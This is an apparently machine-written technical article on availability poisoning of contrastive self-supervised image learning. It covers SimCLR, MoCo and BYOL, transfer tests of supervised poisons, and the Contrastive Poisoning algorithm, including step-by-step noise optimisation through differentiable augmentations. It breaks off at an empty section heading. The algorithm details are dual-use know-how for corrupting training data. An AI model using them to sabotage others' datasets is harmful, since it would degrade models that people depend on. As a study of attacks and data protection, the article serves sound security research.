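# Availability poisoning of contrastive self-supervised learning

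## Contrastive learning and what an availability attack tries to do to it

Availability poisoning is an attack in which someone alters training data so that a model trained on it performs badly on all ordinary inputs. With images, the alteration is usually noise added to every picture, too faint for a person to notice. Researchers also call the technique indiscriminate poisoning. When the owner of the pictures adds the noise to stop strangers from training on them, the usual name is unlearnable examples.

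Early availability attacks on deep networks targeted supervised learning, where a network learns from images with labels such as "cat" or "truck". Contrastive learning needs no labels and trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (a feature vector), by comparing altered copies of images. A modest labelled set is then enough to train a classifier on these feature vectors. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) was the first study of availability attacks on contrastive learning. The motivation was that a company that wants to use protected images without permission can pick its own training method, and contrastive methods had by then caught up with supervised ones on core tasks.

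### How SimCLR trains an encoder

SimCLR, introduced by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is the simplest of the contrastive methods that recur in this literature. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two random variants of each, called views, by cropping a patch and resizing it, sometimes flipping it, distorting the colours and blurring the result. This gives $2N$ views. The encoder $f$ turns view $\tilde{x}_i$ into a feature vector $h_i = f(\tilde{x}_i)$. A small second network, the projection head $p$, maps that vector to a shorter one, $z_i = p(h_i)$, and the loss uses only the $z_i$. After training, the head is discarded and the encoder is kept.

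Two views of the same image form a positive pair. For a view $i$ with partner $j$, the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch act as negatives. The loss for the pair is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$ is the cosine similarity, which ranges from $-1$ (opposite directions) to $1$ (same direction). The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, and a small $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator covers all $2N-1$ views other than $i$, including its partner. The training loss averages $\ell_{i,j}$ over every positive pair in both orders.

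The fraction is the probability that a classifier would assign to $i$'s partner if it had to pick that partner out of the whole batch. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) named this kind of loss InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, where they used it to predict later parts of a signal from earlier ones. Chen and colleagues called their version NT-Xent, but *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) writes SimCLR's objective as InfoNCE applied in both directions, and the poisoning literature does the same. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) notes that the loss is still widely used.

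In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, He, Zha and Katabi trained SimCLR with batches of 512 and $\tau = 0.5$, which gives each view 1,022 negatives. An encoder that returned the same vector for every image would have a loss of $\log 1023$, about 6.9. If partners coincided exactly and all negatives were at right angles to them, the loss would be about 4.9. The loss falls when partners move closer together, and falls further when the negatives move away from them.

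Any cue that identifies an image's partner will lower the loss, whether or not it relates to what the image shows. A cue that lowers the loss without relying on the image's content is a shortcut. Chen and colleagues found a natural example. When random cropping is the only alteration, two patches of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. They conjectured that networks exploit this. In their tests, no single type of alteration produced good features, even though the model could identify the positive pairs almost perfectly.

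To discourage shortcuts, SimCLR combines cropping with strong colour distortion. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, raising the distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength increased SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7% with the same change. Because contrastive training is known to be prone to learning shortcuts, an attacker might plant one deliberately. But the planted pattern has to survive cropping, recolouring and blurring, whereas supervised training usually alters images much less.

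### What MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam change

He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, kept the InfoNCE loss and changed the source of the negatives. Their method, MoCo, stores the vectors of recent batches in a queue, so the number of negatives no longer depends on how many images fit in memory at once. A second encoder, the momentum encoder, computes the stored vectors. Its parameters $\theta_k$ trail behind those of the main encoder, $\theta_q$, by the rule

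$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q$$

with $m = 0.999$ by default, so that vectors from different batches stay comparable. The MoCo experiments also turned up a second accidental shortcut. Batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales values using the statistics of the batch, apparently leaked information between images, and the network reached a low loss without learning good features. Shuffling the images across processors cured it.

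BYOL, from Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, drops the negatives. An online network receives one view and predicts the vector that a target network computes from the other view; the target is again a slow average of the online network. If $z$ is the online vector, $z'$ the target vector and $q$ a small predictor network, the loss is

$$2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(q(z), z')$$

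which BYOL computes in both directions. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would make this loss zero, a failure known as collapse. Training does not in practice end there, and Grill and colleagues attributed this to the predictor together with the slowly moving target.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that the moving average was not essential. Their method, SimSiam, runs both views through one encoder and applies a predictor to one of the outputs. It treats the other output as a constant when computing gradients, an operation called stop-gradient. SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, but removing stop-gradient made the outputs collapse and reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the level of guessing.

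Poisoning studies group all four methods under contrastive learning because all four train on agreement between views. BYOL and SimSiam are not strictly contrastive, since they use no negative pairs.

### Alignment, uniformity and the linear probe

Two quantities describe what a contrastive encoder has learned, and much of the later argument about how poisons work turns on them. Wang and Isola (2020) defined both in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. Suppose the encoder scales its output to length 1, so that every feature vector is a point on a sphere. Alignment is the average distance between the features of two views $x$ and $x^+$ of one image:

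$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x^+)}\big[\|f(x) - f(x^+)\|_2^{\alpha}\big], \qquad \alpha > 0$$

Uniformity measures how evenly the features of independently drawn images $x$ and $x'$ cover the sphere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'}\big[e^{-t\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2^2}\big], \qquad t > 0$$

Alignment and uniformity are both losses, so lower is better, even though their names suggest the opposite. With the common choice $\alpha = t = 2$, alignment is 0 when partners coincide and 2 when they are at right angles. Uniformity is 0 for a collapsed encoder and close to $-4$ for features spread evenly over a sphere of many dimensions.

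The link to InfoNCE is a theorem. As the number of negatives $M$ goes to infinity, Wang and Isola proved, the contrastive loss minus $\log M$ converges to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x^+)}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\big[e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\big]\Big]$$

where $x^-$ is a negative. Only a perfectly aligned encoder minimises the first term. Perfectly uniform encoders, where they exist, minimise the second. With a finite training set no encoder can achieve both, so real training settles on a compromise. BYOL and SimSiam have no counterpart to the second term in their losses; they pull views together and rely on the design of the network to keep the features apart.

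Neither quantity measures whether the features are useful for telling cats from trucks. To test this, researchers freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its feature vectors with a labelled dataset, and measure accuracy on test images. This classifier is called a linear probe, and Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study the layers inside a network. Because the probe can only compute weighted sums of the features, high accuracy means that the encoder has already separated the classes. The reference point is the probe accuracy after training on clean data, which was 91.8% for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of He, Zha and Katabi.

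Even a badly damaged encoder need not score at chance, because a probe can extract something from very poor features. Grill and colleagues probed a randomly initialised network and got 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%. A second network, trained only to predict the first one's outputs, got 18.8%.

### The threat model

An availability attacker tries to ruin a model's ordinary accuracy, and usually perturbs every image in the training set. Two other attacks also alter training data, but they leave ordinary performance alone and need very few altered examples. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants a chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small checkerboard patch. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked a contrastive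 model that learns from images and captions. Three planted examples among 3 million made it misclassify a chosen image as a chosen class 40% of the time, and about 300 were enough for a backdoor that worked half the time, with no statistically significant loss of ordinary accuracy. Later backdoor research builds on that study, according to *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026).

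The setting that He, Zha and Katabi laid down runs as follows. The attacker starts with clean images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and releases $x_i + \delta_i$ in their place, with the constraint

$$\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon = 8/255$$

Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the bound means that no value may move by more than 8 steps. Call the released set $D_p$. The attacker may not change labels and has no say over the victim's network, its starting parameters or its training routine. Whether the attacker knows which contrastive method the victim will use varies from one experiment to the next. The victim then trains an encoder on the released images and a linear classifier $h$ on a labelled set $D_e$:

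$$f_p = \arg\min_f \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}(f; D_p), \qquad h_p = \arg\min_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(h \circ f_p; D_e)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ is the contrastive loss, for instance InfoNCE, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The lower the accuracy of $h_p \circ f_p$ on clean test images, the stronger the attack. He, Zha and Katabi assumed that $D_e$ is clean, whereas *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) lets the victim train the probe on poisoned images too. This choice affects how much damage a study reports.

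The words "attacker" and "victim" fit sabotage, where an outsider spoils data that a rival or a public project will train on. Most of the recent literature deals with the opposite case, where the "attacker" owns the data and the "victim" is an unauthorised collector. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted people to be able to post a selfie that looks normal but is useless for training a face recogniser. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, considered social media companies, which might alter all user photographs before displaying them so that scraped copies are useless to competitors. He, Zha and Katabi mention hospitals that share pathology slides. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective uses, therefore call the data owner the protector and the collector the adversary.

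The mathematics is the same for a data owner and a saboteur, but the assumptions are not equally plausible. Perturbing every training image is realistic for a hospital or a platform that controls a whole collection. It is much less realistic for a saboteur, who would have to reach most of somebody else's dataset, or for a single user, whose photographs are a small part of what a scraper gathers. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the defender controls only some of the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that an owner also cannot revise the noise after release, while the collector can process the images in any way and at any later date. A saboteur may not care about this limitation. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers have tested most protections only against collectors who adapt little or not at all.

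### Two recipes from supervised learning

For a supervised victim, Fowl and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)), y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta), y_i)$$

$F$ is the classifier, $\theta$ its parameters, $y$ the label and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss; the noise must stay within the bound $\epsilon$. The attacker picks the noise so that a model trained on the noisy images has as high a loss as possible on clean ones. Nobody can solve this directly for a deep network, because each improvement to the noise would require differentiating through the victim's entire training run. Practical attacks therefore solve an easier problem instead. Most later work followed two of these simplifications, both from 2021, which take opposite approaches.

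Error-minimising noise is the invention of Huang and colleagues. It solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta), y)\Big]$$

Both minimisations lower the same loss, one by adjusting the model and the other by adjusting the noise. The procedure alternates. The model trains for a fixed number of steps, and then the noise on each image changes by projected gradient descent, which repeats the update

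$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t - a \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F(x'_t;\theta), y))\big)$$

Each update moves every colour value a small distance $a$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the result to within $\epsilon$ of the original image. The alternation stops once the model's error rate drops below a set threshold. Huang and colleagues keep the number of model steps small so that much of the reduction in loss comes from the noise. The method assumes that a network learns from its errors, so if the noise already makes the error on an image close to zero, the image contributes almost nothing to training.

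The noise can be sample-wise, meaning different for every image, or class-wise, meaning one pattern shared by all images of a class. Class-wise noise takes less work to make but is easier for a suspicious collector to spot. The two probably work differently, as Huang and colleagues observed. A pattern that appears on every cat and on nothing else is a direct substitute for the label, so a network can classify the training set from the pattern alone. Sample-wise noise has no such explicit tie to the class.

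Fowl and colleagues went the other way with error-maximising noise. They first train a classifier on clean data, fix its parameters at $\theta^*$, and then solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*), y_i), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

This is the standard way to make adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a trained network to err. The new step is to use them as training data with their original labels, which Fowl and colleagues named adversarial poisoning. A class-targeted variant instead minimises $\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*), \pi(y_i))$, where $\pi$ assigns each class a different, wrong class. For example, all cat images might acquire features associated with trucks. Because the model stays fixed, the method does not alternate between updating the model and updating the perturbations, which makes it simpler to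 run on images that arrive over time.

Fowl and colleagues suggest that images with a high loss can be as harmful as images with a low one because adversarial noise contains real features of the wrong class, which people barely notice but networks detect strongly. A victim model trained on cat images with truck features under the label "cat" learns to associate truck features with that label, much as if someone had shuffled the labels. To check this, they gave each poisoned image the label that the original classifier had wrongly predicted for it. Models trained on the relabelled images did almost as well on clean test images as models trained on clean data.

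The two groups disagreed about whether the second recipe works. Huang and colleagues reported that networks learned well despite sample-wise error-maximising noise. Fowl and colleagues found this noise stronger than error-minimising noise, and it reduced supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. Huang and colleagues used 20 steps of gradient descent, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and simulated image augmentation while making the noise. These differences may account for much of the gap.

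Both objectives use the label $y$ and a classifier's loss, but a contrastive victim uses neither to train its encoder. An attacker can replace $\mathcal{L}$ with a contrastive loss, as He, Zha and Katabi did, or keep the supervised loss and make the noise using augmentation as strong as contrastive learning uses, as Wang and colleagues did.

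## Transfer tests: poisons made for supervised learning against contrastive training

A transfer test measures the linear-probe accuracy of a contrastive model trained on images that were poisoned to disrupt supervised learning. A supervised network trained on the same images serves as the comparison and confirms that the poison works on supervised learning. Several groups have run this test on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, and their results agree closely.

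### Error-minimising noise

In the experiments of He, Zha and Katabi, unlearnable examples reduced supervised accuracy to 19.9%, but SimCLR still reached 91.3%, half a point below its result on clean data. MoCo reached 90.9% and BYOL 91.6%. Random noise with the same limit of 8/255, included as a control, lowered SimCLR to 90.4%, MoCo to 90.1% and BYOL to 90.7%. Noise optimised against supervised learning thus did slightly less harm to the contrastive methods than random noise did.

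*Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found an even wider contrast, with error-minimising noise reducing supervised accuracy from 93.8% to 14.7% but lowering SimCLR's by only 0.2 points. The paper reports a similar result for synthetic noise, which the attacker draws, without optimisation, from a hand-designed distribution that makes the classes easy to tell apart. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) tested error-minimising noise on four contrastive methods. Supervised accuracy was 18.5%, while SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam were all between 88.8% and 89.3%, compared with 90.6% to 92.0% on clean data. In the most recent repeat, *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured 89.5% for SimCLR, compared with 91.7% on clean data.

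The noise is somewhat more harmful on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images spread over 100 classes. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced SimCLR's accuracy from 63.5% to 55.3% and SimSiam's from 62.5% to 52.8%, though BYOL lost less than two points. Supervised accuracy fell much further, from 75.6% to 15.6%.

### The poisons that do transfer

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 13 supervised attacks on SimCLR. Ten of them left its accuracy between 86.1% and 90.6%, compared with 91.3% on clean data. These ten differ widely in design. One alters a single pixel in each image, another adds patterns from an autoregressive process (in which each value depends on its neighbours), and three target victims who use adversarial training.

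The other three attacks use error-maximising noise. Class-targeted adversarial poisoning limited SimCLR to 48.4% accuracy, and the untargeted version limited it to 41.5%. Self-ensemble protection (SEP) also makes adversarial examples, but against several checkpoints saved during training, and it limited SimCLR to 37.3%.

Every other group that tested adversarial poisoning also found that it harmed contrastive victims more than error-minimising noise did, though by a smaller margin. SimCLR reached 81.5% in experiments by He, Zha and Katabi and 75.3% in experiments by Liu and colleagues. The results differ partly because some experiments trained the probe on clean images and others on poisoned ones.

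The damage also depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues found that adversarial poisoning reduced the accuracy of all four contrastive methods to between 26% and 29%, less than half their clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues found a reversal there, with the untargeted version reducing SimCLR to 11.1% but supervised learning only to 42.7%. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes and larger images, their class-targeted version lowered SimCLR's accuracy by only 6.4 points, from 55.3% to 48.9%, while supervised accuracy fell from 66.2% to 11.5%. It is hard to draw a simple rule from these figures, except that a poison's strength against supervised learning poorly predicts its strength against contrastive learning.

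CUDA is another exception. It applies a different random blurring filter to each class instead of using adversarial examples. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2024) compared it with six other supervised poisons, using SimCLR as the contrastive victim. The trained models had the following accuracies on clean test images, in per cent:

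| Poison | Supervised, CIFAR-10 | SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | Supervised, ImageNet-100 | SimCLR, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 90.6 | 77.7 | 71.0 |
| Error-minimising noise | 32.5 | 88.5 | 6.3 | 50.0 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 18.9 | 86.7 | 14.2 | 65.3 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 12.5 | 75.8 | 8.2 | 41.8 |
| Linearly separable patterns | 21.5 | 88.9 | 6.6 | 62.1 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 27.2 | 87.8 | 51.0 | 62.2 |
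| Autoregressive noise | 11.0 | 86.9 | not tested | not tested |
| CUDA | 21.9 | 66.6 | 6.1 | 26.1 |

CUDA did the most damage to SimCLR on both datasets, but the comparison is uneven because the 8/255 limit does not apply to CUDA's blur, which can be visible.

Accuracy drops are much larger on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, than on CIFAR-10, but poisoning does not explain all of the difference. Error-minimising noise and adversarial poisoning are slow to generate for large images, so the experimenters made these two poisons for only 20% of the dataset, while the clean baseline used all of it. They also strengthened the linearly separable patterns and the one-pixel shortcut because the original settings had too little effect. Robust error-minimising noise, a variant designed to withstand adversarial training, is a fairer test because it covered the full dataset at the usual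 strength. It lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 5.7 points.

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, were more pessimistic about contrastive training as a defence. In *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense*, they tested it against seven poisons and concluded that on ImageNet-100 it often falls far short of training on clean data. Their setup had the same 20% limitation for three of the poisons. Even so, the near-immunity seen on CIFAR-10 probably should not be taken as a general property of contrastive learning.

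### Two explanations for the failures

The first explanation is that contrastive training has no label to predict. He, Zha and Katabi argue that supervised poisons produce noise that clusters by class and so stands in for the label. Noise that marks the class should therefore not minimize the contrastive loss.

Error-minimising noise fits the description. When Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the noise alone, it assigned 99.3% of the perturbations to the correct class. Autoregressive noise fits much less well, scoring 42.1% on the same test. Yet it cut supervised accuracy to 17.4% in their experiments and, as the table shows, SimCLR largely resists it too. A deep network can evidently extract a class cue from autoregressive noise that a linear classifier cannot. The explanation therefore works better as a claim about class information in general than as one about neat clusters.

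It is also too strong to say that a class marker is useless to a contrastive learner. Consider SimCLR with a batch of 512 images, a temperature of 0.5 and ten equally common classes. Suppose the encoder ignores the pictures and maps every image to one of ten vectors according to the class marker, with the ten vectors spread as far apart as possible. The cosine similarity between two classes is then $-1/9$. Each view has about 102 negatives with exactly its own vector and about 920 with a different one, so the InfoNCE loss is roughly

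$$\log\left(103\,e^{2} + 920\,e^{-2/9}\right) - 2 \approx 5.3$$

With these settings the loss is 6.9 for a collapsed encoder and 4.9 for matched partners with negatives at right angles, so the class marker alone achieves about four-fifths of that reduction. But the encoder cannot use the marker to tell one cat from another. To lower the loss further, it needs features that differ between images of the same class, and the content of the pictures is an obvious candidate.

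BYOL is harder to reconcile with this account. It has no negatives, so its loss does not penalise an encoder for giving all cats the same vector, and a class marker that survived augmentation could bring the loss to zero. Yet BYOL reached 91.6% on unlearnable examples. This does not refute the account, because the loss alone is a poor predictor of what BYOL learns. BYOL also avoids collapse in practice, even though collapse would bring the loss to zero.

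The second explanation is that contrastive training uses stronger augmentation. Wang and colleagues used flips and slight shifts with supervised victims, and an attacker who tunes noise for those has no reason to expect it to survive cropping, recolouring and greyscaling.

Each operation damages the noise in its own way:

- Enlarging a patch moves the pattern, changes its scale and smooths out fine detail. A crop can also remove a one-pixel marker altogether.
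- Colour distortion can change pixel values by much more than the 8 steps out of 255 that the attacker may use.
- Greyscale conversion replaces three colour values with one weighted average, which erases any part of the noise that consists of differences between colours.

Huang, Styborski and colleagues favour this account and add that if augmentation distorts the noise differently in each view, a feature based on the noise will differ between views, so the encoder does better without it. Their results with the one-pixel poison offer some support. It reduced supervised accuracy to 27.2% on CIFAR-10 but only to 51.0% on ImageNet-100, where the supervised victim also cropped and resized its images. The poison was weaker there even though the victim trained with labels, and they attribute this to the cropping.

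The two explanations are compatible. He, Zha and Katabi, who put the label explanation first, also warn that strong augmentation can make a poison ineffective if the attacker doesn't account for it. Styborski and colleagues credit augmentation combined with an objective that distinguishes individual images.

### Why transfer tests cannot choose between them

A transfer test shows whether a poison ruins a training procedure, but not why, because supervised and contrastive procedures differ in several ways at once. Contrastive training uses a different loss and different augmentation, fits its classifier in a separate stage, and often runs for longer. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the contrastive victim trained for 1,000 passes over the data and the supervised victim for 200. Both explanations predict that error-minimising noise will fail against SimCLR, so repeating that result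 cannot favour either one.

The exceptions are more informative but also ambiguous. CUDA's filters carry class information and nothing that identifies an individual image, so a strict version of the label explanation predicts little harm to SimCLR. The augmentation explanation fits the result better, since a blur covers the whole image and remains after cropping, flipping and recolouring. But blurring also removes detail, so SimCLR may score badly because it trained on poor images, whether or not it learned the filters as a shortcut. A control that applies the same blur to every class would help separate the two effects.

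Adversarial poisoning poses a similar difficulty because it transfers better than error-minimising noise, even though both are made using labels. This may be because adversarial noise contains features of real objects, which an encoder might learn with or without labels. Fowl and colleagues also simulated augmentation when they made the noise, which may have made it more robust to augmentation.

Of these tests, those on supervised contrastive learning come closest to separating the effects of labels and augmentation, because the method uses strong augmentation but treats all images of the same class as positive pairs. If error-minimising noise fails in contrastive training because labels are absent, it should work here. Liu and colleagues found that it did not, with accuracy at 89.0% compared with 94.8% on clean data, which points towards augmentation as the cause. With class-targeted adversarial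 poisoning, however, supervised contrastive learning reached only 60.6%, about 15 points less than the unsupervised methods, which suggests that labels matter for at least some poisons. Neither result is conclusive, because supervised contrastive learning also replaces the usual classification loss.

An accuracy of 90% shows that the encoder has learned useful content, but the encoder may have learned the poison as well. Styborski and colleagues found signs of this with adversarial poisoning, where a contrastively trained model classified poisoned images markedly better than clean ones. To choose between the explanations, researchers have to vary the loss and the augmentation separately and examine the features.

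### Contrastive training as a way round data protection

A data collector can take advantage of the poison's failure without knowing why it fails. If a classifier trained on a scraped, labelled dataset turns out to be useless, the collector can train an encoder on the same images with SimCLR, without the labels, and then use the labels to fit a classifier on the encoder's features. Ren and colleagues describe this method, using the poisoned images in both stages, and report that the result is comparable to a model trained on unperturbed data.

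A collector facing a fully protected dataset may have no clean data to train the probe. Even with a poisoned probe, ten of the thirteen attacks that Wang and colleagues tested left accuracy above 86%. This is better evidence that most protection made for supervised learning fails in practice, at least on small images, than any result with a clean probe.

Contrastive training takes more computation than supervised learning. It was also less accurate in tests by Wang and colleagues, even on clean CIFAR-10 images, where SimCLR scored 91.3% and supervised learning 95.5%. With unlearnable examples, SimCLR reached 89.0%. These drawbacks seem small for a collector whose alternative is a classifier with an accuracy of around 20%.

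Supervised accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of protection for a data owner. Wang and colleagues propose worst-case accuracy, the highest accuracy a victim reaches with any of the training methods tried, so a lower value means a stronger attack. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a victim training on data with error-minimising noise reaches 18.5% accuracy under supervised training but 89.3% on this measure. For adversarial poisoning, the figures are 6.9% and 76.7%. The measure can also reverse the ranking of two poisons. Autoregressive noise was the strongest poison in the table against supervised learning on CIFAR-10, but a victim who also tries SimCLR reaches 86.9% on data poisoned with it, about 20 points more than on data poisoned with CUDA.

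A developer who routinely trains encoders without labels would get past most of these protective poisons without noticing they were there.

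## Contrastive Poisoning: an attack on the contrastive loss itself

An attacker who expects contrastive training can generate the noise using a contrastive loss. He, Zha and Katabi built the first such attack and named it Contrastive Poisoning, though Ren and colleagues call it Unlearnable Contrastive Learning. The method adapts error-minimising noise, and its basic form needs no labels. The adaptation requires more than changing the loss, because the noise has to remain effective under strong augmentation, and two of the likely victim methods, MoCo and BYOL, process images with two encoders instead of one.

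### The joint minimisation

The attacker picks a contrastive method, such as SimCLR, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\delta:\ \|\delta(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\{x_i\}_{i=1}^{B}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\ \{x_i+\delta(x_i)\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)\Big]$$

Here $B$ is the number of images in a batch, $\delta(x)$ is the noise on image $x$, $f_\theta$ is an encoder with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ is the loss of the chosen method. The formula is the same as for error-minimising noise, but with a contrastive loss in place of the classifier's loss.

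The attacker wants an encoder with poor features, but the formula does not include accuracy, so a low contrastive loss serves as a proxy. The rationale is that if faint patterns are enough to match the two views of an image, the encoder should be able to lower the loss without learning much about the image's content. But an encoder trained on clean images also reaches a fairly low loss by learning useful features, so experiments are needed to show whether the proxy works.

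The attacker uses the encoder in the formula only to make the noise, then discards it. The victim trains a new encoder from random parameters, and it changes a great deal during training. Noise tuned against a single finished encoder might fail against the earlier stages. Training the noise and the attacker's encoder together exposes the noise to an encoder at every stage, and He, Zha and Katabi warn against fitting the noise too closely to the encoder at any one stage.

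The contrastive loss also differs from a classifier's loss in that it depends on the whole batch. With SimCLR, changing the noise on one cat picture affects how well its two views match and the loss for every other image for which those views serve as negatives. The attacker's gradient includes both effects.

### The algorithm step by step

The sample-wise form, with separate noise for each image, runs as follows on CIFAR-10:

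1. Hold the noise fixed and train the encoder. Draw a batch, add the current noise, make two views of each image, compute the contrastive loss and move $\theta$ a step downhill. Do this 100 times.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and improve the noise. Draw a batch, compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the noise $\delta_i$ on each image, and apply $\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_i - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\big)$ with $\eta = 0.8/255$. Do this five times for the batch, then go on to the next, for 100 batches.
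3. Go back to step 1. After 600 rounds, release the images with their noise.

The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each noise value to the range from $-8/255$ to $8/255$. Suppose the noise on one colour value of one pixel is $7.6/255$ and its gradient is negative, so a higher value would lower the loss. The update adds $0.8/255$ and gives $8.4/255$, which the clip reduces to $8/255$. If the gradient is positive at the next step, the value drops to $7.2/255$. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so each value moves by the same amount however strongly it affects the loss. A value that starts at zero reaches the limit after ten steps in the same direction.

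In total, the encoder takes 60,000 steps and the noise takes 300,000. With batches of 512 images and a training set of 50,000, each image's noise is updated about 3,000 times. There are so many updates because the attack optimises noise for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, which makes more than 150 million values across the training set.

In the class-wise form, all images of a class $y$ share one pattern $\delta_y$. The attacker adds up the gradients from the images of that class in the batch and takes the sign of the sum:

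$$\delta_y \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_y - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} g_i\Big)\Big)$$

CIFAR-10 then needs only ten patterns, or about 31,000 values. He, Zha and Katabi ran 200 rounds, each with 20 encoder steps and 20 noise steps. They switched between the two more often because every batch contains many images of each class, so a class pattern adapts quickly and could easily overfit to the current encoder.

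### Gradients through the augmentations

The encoder never receives $x_i + \delta_i$ itself. It receives two randomly altered views, $t_1(x_i+\delta_i)$ and $t_2(x_i+\delta_i)$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ stand for random combinations of cropping, flipping and recolouring. To find out how the noise affects the loss, the attacker has to trace the effect through these alterations. By the chain rule, the gradient is

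$$g_i = \sum_{v=1}^{2} \left(\frac{\partial\, t_v(x_i+\delta_i)}{\partial \delta_i}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{t_v(x_i+\delta_i)}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$$

This is possible because every alteration that SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL commonly use is differentiable, as He, Zha and Katabi show one by one.

Brightness is the simplest case. The adjusted image is $O = r_b I$, where $I$ is the input and $r_b$ is a random factor. The derivative of each output value is $r_b$ with respect to the input value at the same position and zero with respect to all others, so the attacker passes a gradient back through the adjustment by multiplying it by $r_b$. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is $-2$ in a view with $r_b = 1.5$ and $+4$ in a view with $r_b = 0.5$. The correct total is $-3 + 2 = -1$, so the attacker should increase the noise at that pixel. An attacker who ignored the brightness change would get $-2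 + 4 = +2$ and decrease the noise instead.

Conversion to greyscale has a stronger effect. Each output value is $0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, so noise that raises red by 8 steps and lowers green by 4 changes the result by only 0.04 of a step. Because the three weights are positive, the gradients from a greyscale view have the same sign for all three colours of a pixel. The updates therefore favour noise that changes the colours in the same direction, which survives the conversion.

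Cropping and resizing make each output pixel a weighted sum of nearby input pixels, and the gradient flows back to those pixels with the same weights. Pixels outside the crop receive no gradient from that view. Over thousands of random crops, the attacker selects noise that lowers the loss wherever the crop falls.

Kornia, an open-source library, already offered differentiable versions of these operations. He, Zha and Katabi wrote their own to match the image-processing software that victims typically use, which differed from Kornia's. They did not measure how much differentiable augmentation contributes to their attack. Because Contrastive Poisoning changes the loss and the augmentation together, it remains unclear whether the supervised poisons in the transfer tests fail because of the labels or the augmentation.

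### Gradients through the momentum encoder

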